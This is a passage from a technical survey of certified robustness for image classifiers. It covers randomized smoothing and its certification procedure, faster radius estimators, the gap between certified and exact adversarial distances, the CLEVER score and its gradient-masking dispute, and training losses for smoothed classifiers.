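Every method in the previous section works from a network's weights, so the computation it needs depends on the network's size and design. Randomized smoothing needs only the labels that a classifier returns. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the version of its guarantee that most later work uses. They applied it to ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, where no other certified defence was feasible at the time. The method's drawbacks are that its certificates hold only with a stated probability and apply to a modified classifier instead of the original network.

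### The smoothed classifier

Let $f$ be any classifier, the base classifier. To smooth it, add Gaussian noise to the input, which means adding to each input value an independent random number from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the label that $f$ gives most often on such noisy copies:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P(f(x + \varepsilon) = c), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

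Write $p_A$ for the probability of that most frequent label. If $p_A$ is above 1/2, no perturbation with an $\ell_2$ norm below

$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

changes the decision of $g$. Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a bell-curve variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is at most $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. With $\sigma = 0.5$, a $p_A$ of 0.9 gives a radius of 0.64, 0.99 gives 1.16 and 0.999 gives 1.55.

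Cohen and colleagues also proved a version that uses the probability $p_B$ of the runner-up, with radius $\frac{\sigma}{2}(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B))$. This version gives a larger radius when the remaining votes are spread over many labels. If $p_A$ is 0.6 and $p_B$ is 0.1, the radius is $0.77\sigma$, compared with $0.25\sigma$ from the simpler formula. In practice, researchers usually set $p_B$ to its largest possible value, $1 - p_A$, which gives the same radius as the simpler formula.

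### Why the worst case is a flat boundary

If an attacker shifts the input by $\delta$, the noisy copies come from the same bell curve, now centred on $x + \delta$. The theorem assumes only that $f$ returns label A on a share $p_A$ of the copies around $x$, so the proof uses the worst case, which is the classifier that has this share around $x$ and loses the most votes for A after the shift.

The shift makes some points more likely to be drawn and others less. At a point $x'$, the ratio of the new density to the old one is

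$$\exp\left(\frac{\delta \cdot (x' - x)}{\sigma^2} - \frac{\|\delta\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

This ratio depends only on how far $x'$ lies from $x$ in the direction of $\delta$, and it grows with that distance. The votes for A therefore fall the most if $f$ returns A where the ratio is low and another label where it is high. That classifier has a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$, and since a share $p_A$ of the original noise must fall on the A side, the boundary is at a distance of $\sigma \Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ from $x$. After the shift, the share of votes for A is

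$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

which is above 1/2 exactly when $\|\delta\|_2$ is below $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. With $p_A = 0.9$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, a shift of 0.4 leaves A with at least 68% of the votes, and a shift of 0.64 may leave it with only half.

No formula that uses only $p_A$ can guarantee a larger radius, because the flat-boundary classifier's smoothed decision flips just beyond $R$. For linear classifiers the bound is exact. In the earlier example with $w = (3, 4)$, the input was 1 unit from the boundary. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the noise leaves the label unchanged with probability $\Phi(2)$, or 97.7%, so the radius is $0.5 \times 2 = 1$. With $\sigma = 1$, the probability drops to $\Phi(1)$, or 84.1%, and the radius is again 1.

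Later researchers found a second proof, which connects smoothing to the Lipschitz bounds of the previous section. For any $f$, the quantity $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ changes by at most $1/\sigma$ per unit of distance. This quantity is a margin that reaches zero when $p_A$ falls to one half, and dividing it by the Lipschitz constant $1/\sigma$ gives $R$. The noise alone determines this constant, so it doesn't depend on the network's depth, unlike the product of the layers' constants.

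### Which classifier the certificate protects

Cullen and colleagues stress that this procedure certifies the smoothed classifier $g$. The base classifier $f$ may be as fragile as before. Suppose the input is a single number and $f$ returns A everywhere except between 0.01 and 0.02, where it returns B. At $x = 0$, a change of 0.01 flips the output of $f$. But noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ lands in that strip only 0.8% of the time, so $p_A$ is 0.992 and the certified radius of $g$ is 1.2. A company that certified $g$ but ran $f$ on its customers' images would get no protection from the certificate.

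Each prediction by $g$ requires many passes through the network, though far fewer than a certificate does. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies per ImageNet image, which took 0.15 seconds, and got 65% of the images right. Their prediction procedure abstains when the two leading labels have similar counts. It abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. A perturbation just inside the certified radius can't change the decision of $g$, but an attacker can use one to bring A's share so close to one half that the procedure usually abstains.

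### From noisy copies to a radius

Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it from below:

1. Run $f$ on a small number of noisy copies, usually 100, and pick the most frequent label.
2. Run $f$ on $N$ fresh copies and count the hits, the copies that get this label. $N$ is the certification budget.
3. Compute a lower limit $\underline{p}$ for the label's probability that is too high with a chance of at most $\alpha$.
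4. If $\underline{p}$ is above 1/2, return the label with the radius $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p})$. Otherwise abstain.

The limit in step 3 is the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound. With $k$ hits, it is the value of $p$ at which $k$ or more hits would occur with probability exactly $\alpha$:

$$\sum_{j=k}^{N} \binom{N}{j}\, p^j (1-p)^{N-j} = \alpha.$$

Step 2 needs fresh copies because a label that won the first count by chance would keep that advantage if the same copies were counted again. If two labels are exactly tied, either can get ahead by chance, so reusing the copies would double the risk of a false certificate. The procedure has hardly changed since 2019. *Double Down on Defense* (2026), which applies smoothing to perceptual hashes (short codes for recognising altered copies of an image), also uses separate draws and the same limit.

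Cohen and colleagues set $\alpha$, the maximum risk of a false certificate for each image, to 0.001. A test set of 10,000 images may therefore contain up to ten false certificates on average. The table shows three cases with this $\alpha$ and $\sigma = 0.5$.

| Copies ($N$) | Hits | Lower limit on $p_A$ | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 99,000 | 0.98899 | 1.145 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 0.99993 | 1.906 |
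| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.99312 | 1.232 |

With 99,000 hits, the uncertainty costs very little: if $p_A$ were known to be exactly 0.99, the radius would be 1.163. When every copy is a hit, the budget decides the radius. The chance of $N$ hits in a row is $p^N$, so the lower limit is $\alpha^{1/N}$ and the largest radius that the procedure can ever return is

$$R_{\max} = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(\alpha^{1/N}).$$

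For $N = 100{,}000$ this is $3.81\sigma$. A classifier that gives every input the same label has an infinite flipping distance, but its lower bound is still only $3.81\sigma$, because 100,000 matching labels can't rule out that $f$ gives a different label to one noisy copy in 15,000.

| Copies ($N$) | Largest possible radius | With $\sigma = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $1.50\sigma$ | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | $2.46\sigma$ | 1.23 |
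| 10,000 | $3.20\sigma$ | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | $3.81\sigma$ | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | $4.35\sigma$ | 2.17 |

Each tenfold increase in computing raises the largest certifiable radius by less than the one before. Cohen and colleagues say that certifying a radius of $4\sigma$ takes roughly 100,000 noisy copies of the input, but their formula gives about 218,000. Increasing the confidence by reducing $\alpha$ to 0.0001 lowers the largest certifiable radius at $N = 100{,}000$ only from $3.81\sigma$ to $3.74\sigma$.

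This ceiling also limits the average certified radius, so two averages are comparable only if they were computed with the same $N$ and $\alpha$. Changing $N$ can even reverse the ranking of two classifiers.

### What the noise level does

Raising $\sigma$ increases the certified radius for a given $p_A$, but it also hides more of the image, which lowers $p_A$. On a CIFAR-10 image, $\sigma = 0.5$ changes a typical colour value by about half of the full brightness range. The noise has an $\ell_2$ norm of about 28, more than 14 times the largest radius that 100,000 noisy copies can certify. A network trained without such noise usually fails on these images, so researchers train the base classifier on noisy ones.

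For four $\ell_2$ radii on ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues report which noise level certified the most images:

| $\sigma$ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy at the radii where this $\sigma$ did best |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% at radius 0.5 |
| 0.50 | 57% | 37% at radius 1.0 and 19% at radius 2.0 |
| 1.00 | 44% | 12% at radius 3.0 |

Raising $\sigma$ increases the number of images certified at large radii but lowers overall accuracy. The trade-off is milder for images with more pixels, because neighbouring pixels have similar content but independent noise. Averaging each 4-by-4 block of pixels shrinks a 224-by-224 image to 56 by 56 and cuts the standard deviation of the noise to a quarter, while leaving most of the content visible.

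Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, show the same trade-off on CIFAR-10 with a newer base classifier and 10,000 copies per image. In this classifier, a diffusion model (a network that removes noise) cleans each copy before a second network labels it.

| $\sigma$ | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 35.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
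| 0.5 | 73.5% | 49.5% | 38.2% | 19.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 48.0% | 32.2% | 25.2% | 14.5% | 7.3% | 4.9% |

The zeros appear because, with only 10,000 noisy copies, the procedure can't certify a radius above 0.80 for $\sigma = 0.25$ or 1.60 for $\sigma = 0.5$, however robust the classifier is.

### A different noise level for each image

Some images stay recognisable under heavy noise and others don't, which is a reason to choose $\sigma$ separately for each image. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) explains why doing this naively breaks the proof. The theorem compares the votes at $x$ and at $x + \delta$ under the same noise. If the rule picks $\sigma = 0.5$ for the original image and $\sigma = 1$ for the altered one, the votes at $x$ do not bound the votes at $x + \delta$, and the decision may flip well inside the supposed radius.

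Sun and colleagues proved that the certificate still holds if $\sigma$ stays constant near the image $x$. If the rule picks the same $\sigma$ everywhere within a distance $R_\sigma$ of $x$, and the usual formula with that $\sigma$ gives a radius $R_c$, then the decision can't change within the smaller of $R_\sigma$ and $R_c$. Their proof adapts the Lipschitz argument, and they checked it in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

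To obtain $R_\sigma$, they use a classifier to choose a noise level of 0.25, 0.5 or 1.0 for each image, smooth this classifier with a fixed noise level, and certify its choice. They then certify the label with the chosen $\sigma$. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii, so if the choice is certified up to 0.8 and the label up to 1.1, the final radius is 0.8. Each stage may fail with probability $\alpha/2$, so the whole certificate holds for each image with probability at least $1 - \alpha$ (99.9% in their experiments), the same guarantee that Cohen and colleagues give. With 10,000 noisy copies, splitting $\alpha$ lowers the largest certifiable radius only from $3.20\sigma$ to $3.17\sigma$, but the extra stage raises the time per image from 14 to 23 seconds.

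Dual smoothing's gain in accuracy is less clear. After further training, it certified 45.3% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.5, compared with 39.2% for an earlier method with variable noise. But a fixed $\sigma$ of 0.5 certified 49.5%, and it also did better than dual smoothing at radii 0.75 and 1.25. At 1.75, dual smoothing certified 8.8% and the fixed $\sigma$ certified none, but only because of the sampling budget. With 100,000 noisy copies, the largest radius that the fixed $\sigma$ could certify would have been 1.91. On ImageNet, fixed noise of 0.5 did better than dual smoothing at every listed radius up to 1.5, and fixed noise of 1.0 did better at 2.0. Sun and colleagues show that one classifier can cover the whole range of radii, but a well-chosen fixed $\sigma$ did better at most of them.

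### Cheaper radii

Certifying one ImageNet image took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds, so they tested only 500. At that speed, certifying the 50,000 images that researchers commonly use for testing would take more than 1,500 hours on one graphics processor.

The simplest way to reduce computation is to draw fewer copies. The Clopper–Pearson limit is valid for any $N$, so each certificate still holds with probability $1 - \alpha$, and only the radius shrinks. *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency* (Seferis, Kollias and Cheng, 2024) measured this shrinkage using Cohen and colleagues' classifiers. On CIFAR-10 with $\sigma = 0.5$, the average radius fell from 0.501 with 10,000 copies to 0.430 with 1,000 (14% smaller) and 0.276 with 100 (45% smaller). On ImageNet, drawing a tenth as many copies reduced the average radius by between 18% and 30%,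 depending on $\sigma$.

Seferis and colleagues also derived a formula for predicting what a larger budget would give. For images with $p_A$ above 0.8, the radius from $N$ copies is roughly a fraction

$$1 - 1.64\,\frac{z_\alpha}{\sqrt{N}}$$

of the radius from unlimited copies, where $z_\alpha$ is 3.09 for $\alpha = 0.001$. With 1,000 copies this is 84%. The formula is an approximation, and a radius extrapolated with it is not a certificate. It is also too optimistic for the easiest images. It predicts that cutting the budget from 100,000 to 1,000 costs about 15% of the radius, but an image on which every copy is a hit drops from $3.81\sigma$ to $2.46\sigma$, a loss of 35%.

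In *RRISE*, Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) avoid drawing noisy copies of each new image. They train a second network, the surrogate, to predict from a clean image how the votes on its noisy copies would be divided. Since the surrogate may be overconfident, they calibrate it on images it did not see in training. For each of these, they draw noisy copies, compute the Clopper–Pearson limit and record how far the surrogate's probability exceeds it. They then choose an offset large enough to cover about 75% of these excesses and subtract it from every later prediction. If the surrogate predicts 0.97 and the offset is 0.05, the radius is $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(0.92)$, or $1.41\sigma$. Because no prediction can exceed 1, an offset of that size also creates a new ceiling on the radius of $\Phi^{-1}(0.95)\,\sigma$, or $1.64\sigma$.

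This procedure is fast but gives a much weaker guarantee. In the main experiments, the lower limit is valid with a probability of at least 75%, averaged over images from the same source as the calibration set rather than guaranteed for each image. Mistakes may be concentrated among the images that receive certificates. If half of all images get a positive radius, half of those radii could be wrong without violating the 75% guarantee. Park and colleagues also tried stricter settings, up to 99%.

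At the 75% level, the surrogate gave 70.3% of CIFAR-10 images a correct label and a positive radius, compared with 70.9% for direct sampling with 10,000 copies and the same tolerance for error. After about 50,000 images, the surrogate has saved as much computation as its training took. Park and colleagues warn that the guarantee may fail if the images change after calibration. The guarantee also doesn't cover images altered by an attacker, because they no longer come from the same source as the calibration images.

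Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, extend an average guarantee to altered images. Their method approves or rejects each prediction at one preset radius. It limits how often an approved prediction is one that an attack within that radius has flipped, provided that the unaltered originals come from the same source as the calibration images. In their ImageNet experiment, the limit was 5% of all inputs, on average. At a radius of 0.14, the method approved 56% of images with 51 passes through the network per image, while ordinary smoothing certified 70% with 2,000. Because the method tests only one radius, it doesn't produce a distance for each image that could be averaged.

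Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, replace the noisy copies with a calculation. They approximate most of the network by a linear function near the image, calculate how noise would spread the scores, and fit a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of probabilities. They then draw samples from it, count how often the chosen label has the highest probability, and apply the Clopper–Pearson formula to the count. This cut the time per CIFAR-10 image from 9.8 to 0.7 seconds. With a smaller network on a Raspberry Pi, a hobby computer, it cut the time from 691 to 1.4 seconds.

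Lin and colleagues describe the result as a formal guarantee, but the confidence level applies only to the fitted distribution, so it isn't the probability that the limit is valid for the real $p_A$. Their theorem bounds the error of the Dirichlet fit up to an unspecified constant when the scores vary little, and it doesn't cover the error of the linear approximation.

Lin and colleagues' results suggest that the total error is large. At $\sigma = 0.5$, a radius of 1.0 requires a $p_A$ of at least 97.7%. Using a network trained without noise, they report correct labels with radii of at least 1.0 for 75.2% of CIFAR-10 images. For direct sampling of such a network, they report 0.0% at that radius, and only 8.4% of images with a correct label and any certificate. With 100,000 copies, the Clopper–Pearson limit is typically within half a percentage point of the true probability, so sampling error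 can't explain the difference. If both figures describe the same network, most of the faster method's radii are not valid lower bounds for the smoothed classifier.

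## How far the proved bounds lie from the true distance

A valid certified radius may be close to the flipping distance or far below it. When a new training method raises the average certified radius, the decision boundary may have moved away from the inputs, the proof may have become tighter, or both. Write $R$ for the average certified radius, $\rho$ for the average flipping distance and $G = \rho - R$ for the gap, counting wrong decisions as zero in both averages. Then

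$$\Delta R = \Delta\rho - \Delta G.$$

Suppose the average certified radius doubles from 0.10 to 0.20. Three very different changes could produce that result:

| | Certified radius | True distance | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| After: boundary farther away, same gap | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| After: same boundary, tighter proof | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| After: boundary nearer, much tighter proof | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

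In the last row the classifier has become easier to attack, although its certified radius has doubled.

In randomized smoothing, drawing more noisy copies of each image raises the average certified radius but leaves the classifier unchanged. $\Delta\rho$ is therefore zero, and the whole increase comes from a tighter proof.

Training can have the same effect, because the tightness of a proof depends on the weights. The two-unit network in the section on weight-based bounds has a flipping distance of 1 at the origin, but interval propagation certifies only 1/2. A network with margin $1 - \text{relu}(x_2)$ has the same flipping distance there, and interval propagation certifies the full distance of 1. Training that turned the first network into the second would double the certified radius without changing the flipping distance.

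Tang bounds the loss from linear relaxation using the vertical distance between the two lines that enclose each ReLU. If the unit's input ranges from a negative $l$ to a positive $u$, Fast-Lin's lines are $-ul/(u-l)$ apart. If the unit cannot switch between active and inactive within the ball, the distance is zero. Training that leaves fewer units able to switch therefore tends to tighten the bound, regardless of how it changes the decision boundary.

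### Exact distances on small networks

Only an exact distance shows directly whether the boundary has moved. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) computed such distances to test adversarial training, which attacks the network during training and teaches it to label the altered images correctly. They trained two copies of a small network with three layers of 24 units on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, using ordinary training for one copy and adversarial training for the other.

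For ten images, they looked for the smallest $\ell_\infty$ change that would produce each of the nine wrong labels, giving 90 distances per network. Each search started with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which used gradient descent to find a small perturbation that produced the wrong label. The exact solver Reluplex then narrowed the range containing the true distance to less than 0.001, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

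Reluplex finished 38 of the 90 searches on the ordinary network and 81 on the adversarially trained one. In the 35 cases it finished on both, the mean distance rose from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. The distance shrank in seven of the 35, by 12.8% on average.

These 35 cases are not a random sample. On the ordinary network, the attack distance averaged 0.042 in the finished cases and 0.063 over all 90, so the solver mostly finished cases with short distances. The published figures still give a minimum for the change over all 90 cases. Before adversarial training, the mean was no more than 0.061, based on the best flips found. Afterwards, the 81 finished cases averaged 0.193, so the mean over all 90 would be about 0.174 even if the other nine distances were zero. The true average therefore grew by a factor of at least 2.8. For any two classifiers, the true distance must have grown if the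 new lower bound exceeds the old upper bound.

The attack alone would have given nearly the same answer, because it overestimated the distance by a similar proportion on both networks. Its mean distance in the 35 cases rose from 0.042 to 0.180, a factor of 4.3. In many individual cases, though, the nearest input that changed the classification was 30% or 40% closer than the one the attack found. Gradient descent had started in the wrong direction and converged on an input farther away, and adding random steps at the start did little to help.

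Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, compared exact distances with certified ones. A mixed-integer program is an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Tjeng and colleagues gave each uncertain ReLU a variable $a$ that is 1 when the unit is active and 0 when it is inactive. For a unit with input $z$ between $l$ and $u$ and output $y$, the constraints are

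$$y \geq 0, \quad y \geq z, \quad y \leq u a, \quad y \leq z - l(1 - a).$$

When $a$ must be either 0 or 1, the program describes the network exactly, because $a = 0$ forces $y = 0$ and $a = 1$ forces $y = z$. Letting $a$ take any value between 0 and 1 makes the program much easier to solve, but its answer is then only a lower bound on the distance, because it allows solutions in which units are partly on, with $a$ strictly between 0 and 1.

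Tjeng and colleagues computed the exact distance to a chosen wrong label for 100 images, using ordinary digit classifiers with two or three hidden layers of 20 units. In the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the best certified bound was less than half the true distance on average, and the gap grew with depth. The average certified radius of such a network could therefore double without any change in the true distance.

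For larger networks, they tested one radius at a time. The table compares the share of test images that an earlier method certified, the share that is truly robust, and the share still classified correctly under projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly steps in the most damaging direction and returns to the ball whenever it leaves. The networks in the first four rows share one design. Each was trained for the radius shown using certified training, which minimises a proved upper bound on the worst loss.

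| Data and training | $\ell_\infty$ radius | Certified earlier | Truly robust | Survived PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, certified | 0.1 | 94.2% | 95.6% | 95.9% |
| MNIST, certified | 0.2 | 82.5% | 89.3% | 90.5% |
| MNIST, certified | 0.3 | 65.0% | 74.2% | 77.3% |
| MNIST, certified | 0.4 | 37.5% | 51.0% | 60.8% |
| MNIST, adversarial (400 units) | 0.1 | 84.6% | 90.3% | 91.0% |
| CIFAR-10, certified | 2/255 | 46.4% | 49.8–50.2% | 51.8% |

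The errors of the certificate and the PGD attack both grow with the radius. At a radius of 0.1, the certificate understated the robust share by 1.4 percentage points and PGD overstated it by 0.3. At 0.4, the errors were 13.5 and 9.8 points. PGD was most likely to miss a perturbation that changes the classification when it lay just inside the radius. Tjeng and colleagues warn that someone could exploit this by training a network so that the smallest such perturbations lie there, which would make it look robust under PGD.

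They also counted uncertain ReLUs in two networks of the same design, with 4,804 ReLUs each. At radius 0.1, an average of 121 units per image were uncertain in the network with certified training, compared with 546 in the one with adversarial training. By Tang's analysis, this difference alone would favour the first network in a comparison of certified radii.

In another experiment, Tjeng and colleagues took a trained digit classifier with 500 hidden units and set the smallest 80% of the weights in the first layer and the smallest 25% in the second to zero. The share of images that their solver certified at radius 0.1 rose from 69.2% to 81.7%. The share misclassified or known to flip within that radius also rose, from 14.4% to 15.0%. The solver ran out of time on 16.5% of images before the change and 3.2% after it, and this drop accounts for the whole rise in certified images. The true robust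 share may have risen or fallen, because it could have been anywhere between 69.2% and 85.6% before the change.

### Between a certificate and an attack

When exact computation is too slow, a certificate still gives a lower bound on the true distance, and an attack gives an upper bound. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) reports both bounds for ten MNIST images. The distance found by the PGD attack was 1.5 to 5 times the certified distance with ordinary or adversarial training, and less than 1.5 times with training that optimises a relaxed bound. Tang summarises this work as showing that even the best relaxation that treats each ReLU separately did not narrow the gap much.

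Ten images are too few for precise ratios, but the pattern agrees with the count of uncertain units. The pattern also means that certified radii can mislead when comparing networks trained differently. Suppose an attack flips the classification at a distance of 0.12 on both networks. If the ratio is 4 for the ordinary network and 1.2 for the one with certified training, their certified radii are 0.03 and 0.10. The second network then looks more than three times as robust, although the attack succeeded at the same distance on both.

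Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, define the "certification gap" at a radius as the share of inputs that are correctly classified but have neither a certificate at that radius nor a proof that a flip exists within it. They obtain both kinds of proof from a bound on curvature, meaning how fast the margin's gradient can change. Let $m$ be the margin over one rival label, $s$ the length of its gradient at the input, and $K$ the curvature bound. After a step of length $d$ in any direction, the margin is at least

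$$m - s d - \tfrac{1}{2} K d^2.$$

After a step straight down the gradient, it is at most

$$m - s d + \tfrac{1}{2} K d^2.$$

The distance at which the first expression reaches zero is a certified radius for that rival. If the second expression reaches zero, a flip must exist within that distance, and no attack is needed to prove it. With $m = 1$, $s = 2$ and $K = 1$, the two distances are 0.449 and 0.586. With $K = 3$, the certified radius shrinks to 0.387 and the second expression never reaches zero, so the method can't prove that a flip exists.

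Entesari and colleagues applied this to a six-layer CIFAR-10 network that they had trained with a penalty on curvature. Its clean accuracy was 56.19%. At an $\ell_2$ radius of 36/255, they certified 47.16% of the test images and proved that the prediction could be flipped for another 6.45%. They conclude that the true robust accuracy is between 47.16% and 49.74%. Their PGD attack lowers the upper limit to 48.46%, the share of images that the network still classified correctly under attack. At most 1.3% of the test images were therefore robust at this radius but not certified.

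The range can be wider on more recent networks. For example, 6.6% of images were undecided on Kaulen's standard CIFAR-10 network from the 2026 verification competition.

The gap can be small at one radius and still be large in the average certified radius. An image with a certified radius of 0.2 and a flipping distance of 1.0 adds nothing to the gap at radius 36/255 (about 0.14), because it is certified there, but it adds 0.8 to the total gap between the distances. The gap in the average is the area between the certified curve and the true curve over all radii. Bounding it requires the smallest attack distance for every image, which a test at a single radius doesn't provide.

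### CLEVER, an estimate of the lower bound

In 2018, exact solvers could not handle ImageNet networks. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, therefore proposed to estimate a lower bound instead of proving one. Their score, CLEVER, is the local Lipschitz bound with the margin's steepest slope estimated from samples:

1. Draw 1,024 random points from a ball of radius $R = 5$, compute the norm of the margin's gradient at each, and keep the largest.
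2. Repeat this 500 times to get 500 maxima.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima and take its upper end, $\hat{a}$, as the steepest slope.
4. Return the margin divided by $\hat{a}$, or $R$ if that is smaller.

When there are several rival labels, the score is the smallest of their results. If the margin is 6, the largest sampled slope is 11.5 and the fitted upper end is 12, the score is 6/12 = 0.5.

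Step 3 relies on extreme value theory. As samples grow, the distribution of their maximum, suitably rescaled, can approach only three families of curves. Weng and colleagues chose the one with a finite upper end, because the slope within the ball has a finite maximum too:

$$P(\text{maximum} \leq y) = \exp\left(-\left(\frac{a - y}{b}\right)^{c}\right) \quad \text{for } y < a.$$

Here $a$ is the upper end, and $b$ and $c$ set the curve's width and shape. The fit allows for slopes somewhat steeper than any in the sample.

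The result is not a certificate, because $\hat{a}$ may be smaller than the true maximum. If a steep region fills one ten-millionth of the ball, there is a 95% chance that all 512,000 points miss it and the fit uses only the gentler slopes elsewhere. Weng and colleagues checked the fit with a standard statistical test, and for nearly all images they found no significant mismatch. But the test compares the curve with the sampled maxima, so it can't detect a region that no sample reached.

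The samples also lie far from the image. If they are drawn uniformly, as Weng and colleagues describe, almost every sample from an $\ell_2$ ball of radius 5 in 3,072 dimensions is more than 4.9 from the centre. On their CIFAR-10 networks, the Carlini–Wagner attack found changes of predicted class at average distances of 0.16 to 0.29.

Comparing the score with attack distances exposes some of the errors. A score above the attack distance can't be a lower bound. These are average $\ell_2$ results for randomly chosen wrong labels:

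| Network | CLEVER | Attack distance |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.299 | 0.647 |
| MobileNet, ImageNet | 0.439 | 0.603 |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 0.466 | 0.595 |
| Seven-layer network, MNIST | 1.227 | 2.005 |
| The same with capped ReLUs, MNIST | 2.565 | 1.923 |

On Inception-v3, the average score was below the average attack distance, but the score exceeded the attack distance for 23% of the images. For ResNet-50 and MobileNet, this happened on 2% of images. Weng and colleagues point out that where the Inception-v3 scores exceeded the attack distance, they did so by a fairly small amount.

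The last two rows show a bigger problem. Capping the ReLUs' outputs, a proposed defence, more than doubled the average score, while the attack distance fell slightly. The new average is higher than the true average distance can be, yet Weng and colleagues took the increase as evidence that the defence worked.

### The dispute over gradient masking

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, constructed a case in which the score fails completely. A staircase function placed in front of a fragile network rounds every brightness value up to one of 255 levels per unit. The network works almost as before, and the nearest inputs that change its classification are about as close. But the staircase is flat except at the jumps, so every sampled gradient is zero, and CLEVER scores the network as if its output were constant. This is an example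 of gradient masking, in which a network's gradients stop being informative while its weaknesses remain.

CLEVER's theory excludes functions with jumps, so Goodfellow replaced each jump with a narrow, steep ramp. Samples are less likely to land on narrower ramps. For all 512,000 samples of a CIFAR-10 image to miss every ramp with 95% probability, the ramps could take up only about one part in 30 billion of each step. The counterexample is still valid because the theory sets no limit on steepness.

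His more practical argument is that computers store numbers with limited precision. Rounding turns any function that isn't constant into a series of tiny jumps, so the theory's conditions never strictly hold. A unit whose output has levelled off can also have a gradient so small that the computer rounds it to zero, which has the same effect as the staircase. CLEVER doesn't detect when this happens, so a user can't tell whether the network is robust or the estimate has failed.

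Weng, Zhang and colleagues replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) that CLEVER is a tool for people who know how their network works. They compute gradients from the raw scores because the final conversion to probabilities levels off. If the network starts with a staircase or a similar transformation, they apply that transformation normally in the forward direction but compute gradients as if it left the image unchanged.

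The test used 100 ImageNet images and a 121-layer network, with two transformations that mask gradients. For the runner-up label, the average score was 0.142 without a transformation, 0.102 with colour values cut from eight bits to three, and 0.115 with JPEG compression. Masking therefore did not inflate the score. However, the Lipschitz theorem doesn't apply to the substituted gradients, because they are not those of the network in use.

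The same reply introduced a second-order CLEVER score, with the formula that Entesari and colleagues later used for their certificates. Entesari and colleagues prove a bound on the curvature, while Weng and colleagues estimate it from samples, so the second-order score is not a certificate either. On a CIFAR-10 network, the second-order score averaged 0.036 for random labels, compared with 0.049 for the original score and an attack distance of 0.264.

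The reply addresses masking that the user knows about. Goodfellow had already acknowledged that such a user could remove the staircase and get a reasonable estimate. His objection about silent failure remains, because Weng and colleagues make an exception for cases where the gradient computation fails but offer no way to detect them.

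## Training experiments with noise-smoothed classifiers

If the noise level $\sigma$ and the certification budget are fixed, training can raise the average certified radius (ACR) of a smoothed classifier only by making it predict the correct label more often on noisy copies of some images. Since 2019, researchers have proposed several loss functions to do this. Most raise the ACR and lower clean accuracy, but the size of both effects depends heavily on the baseline.

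### Gaussian augmentation and SmoothAdv

Let $F_k(x)$ be the probability that the network assigns to label $k$, and $y$ the correct label. The baseline method, Gaussian augmentation, draws $m$ noise samples $\delta_i$ for each training image and minimises the cross-entropy on the noisy copies:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m -\log F_y(x + \delta_i).$$

The cross-entropy loss on a noisy copy is 0 if the network gives the right label a probability of 100%, 0.69 if it gives 50%, and 4.6 if it gives 1%. Cohen and colleagues trained their classifiers with this loss and suspected that one aimed at a chosen radius would do better.

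SmoothAdv moves the image before adding the noise. For each training image, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, search within a distance $\epsilon$ for the altered image that is hardest for the smoothed classifier:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\max_{\|x' - x\|_2 \leq \epsilon} \; -\log\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m F_y(x' + \delta_i)\right).$$

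The search takes up to ten gradient steps. The network then trains on the copies $\hat{x} + \delta_i$, with the same noise samples.

It matters that the average is inside the logarithm. Suppose the right label gets probability 0.999 on one noisy copy and 0.001 on another. The average of the two logarithmic losses is 3.45, nearly all of it from the second copy. The negative logarithm of the average probability is 0.69, which reflects an evenly split vote. An attack can raise the first quantity a lot by further lowering the right label's probability on a copy that is already misclassified, which changes no votes. Cohen and colleagues had tried that version and found it ineffective.

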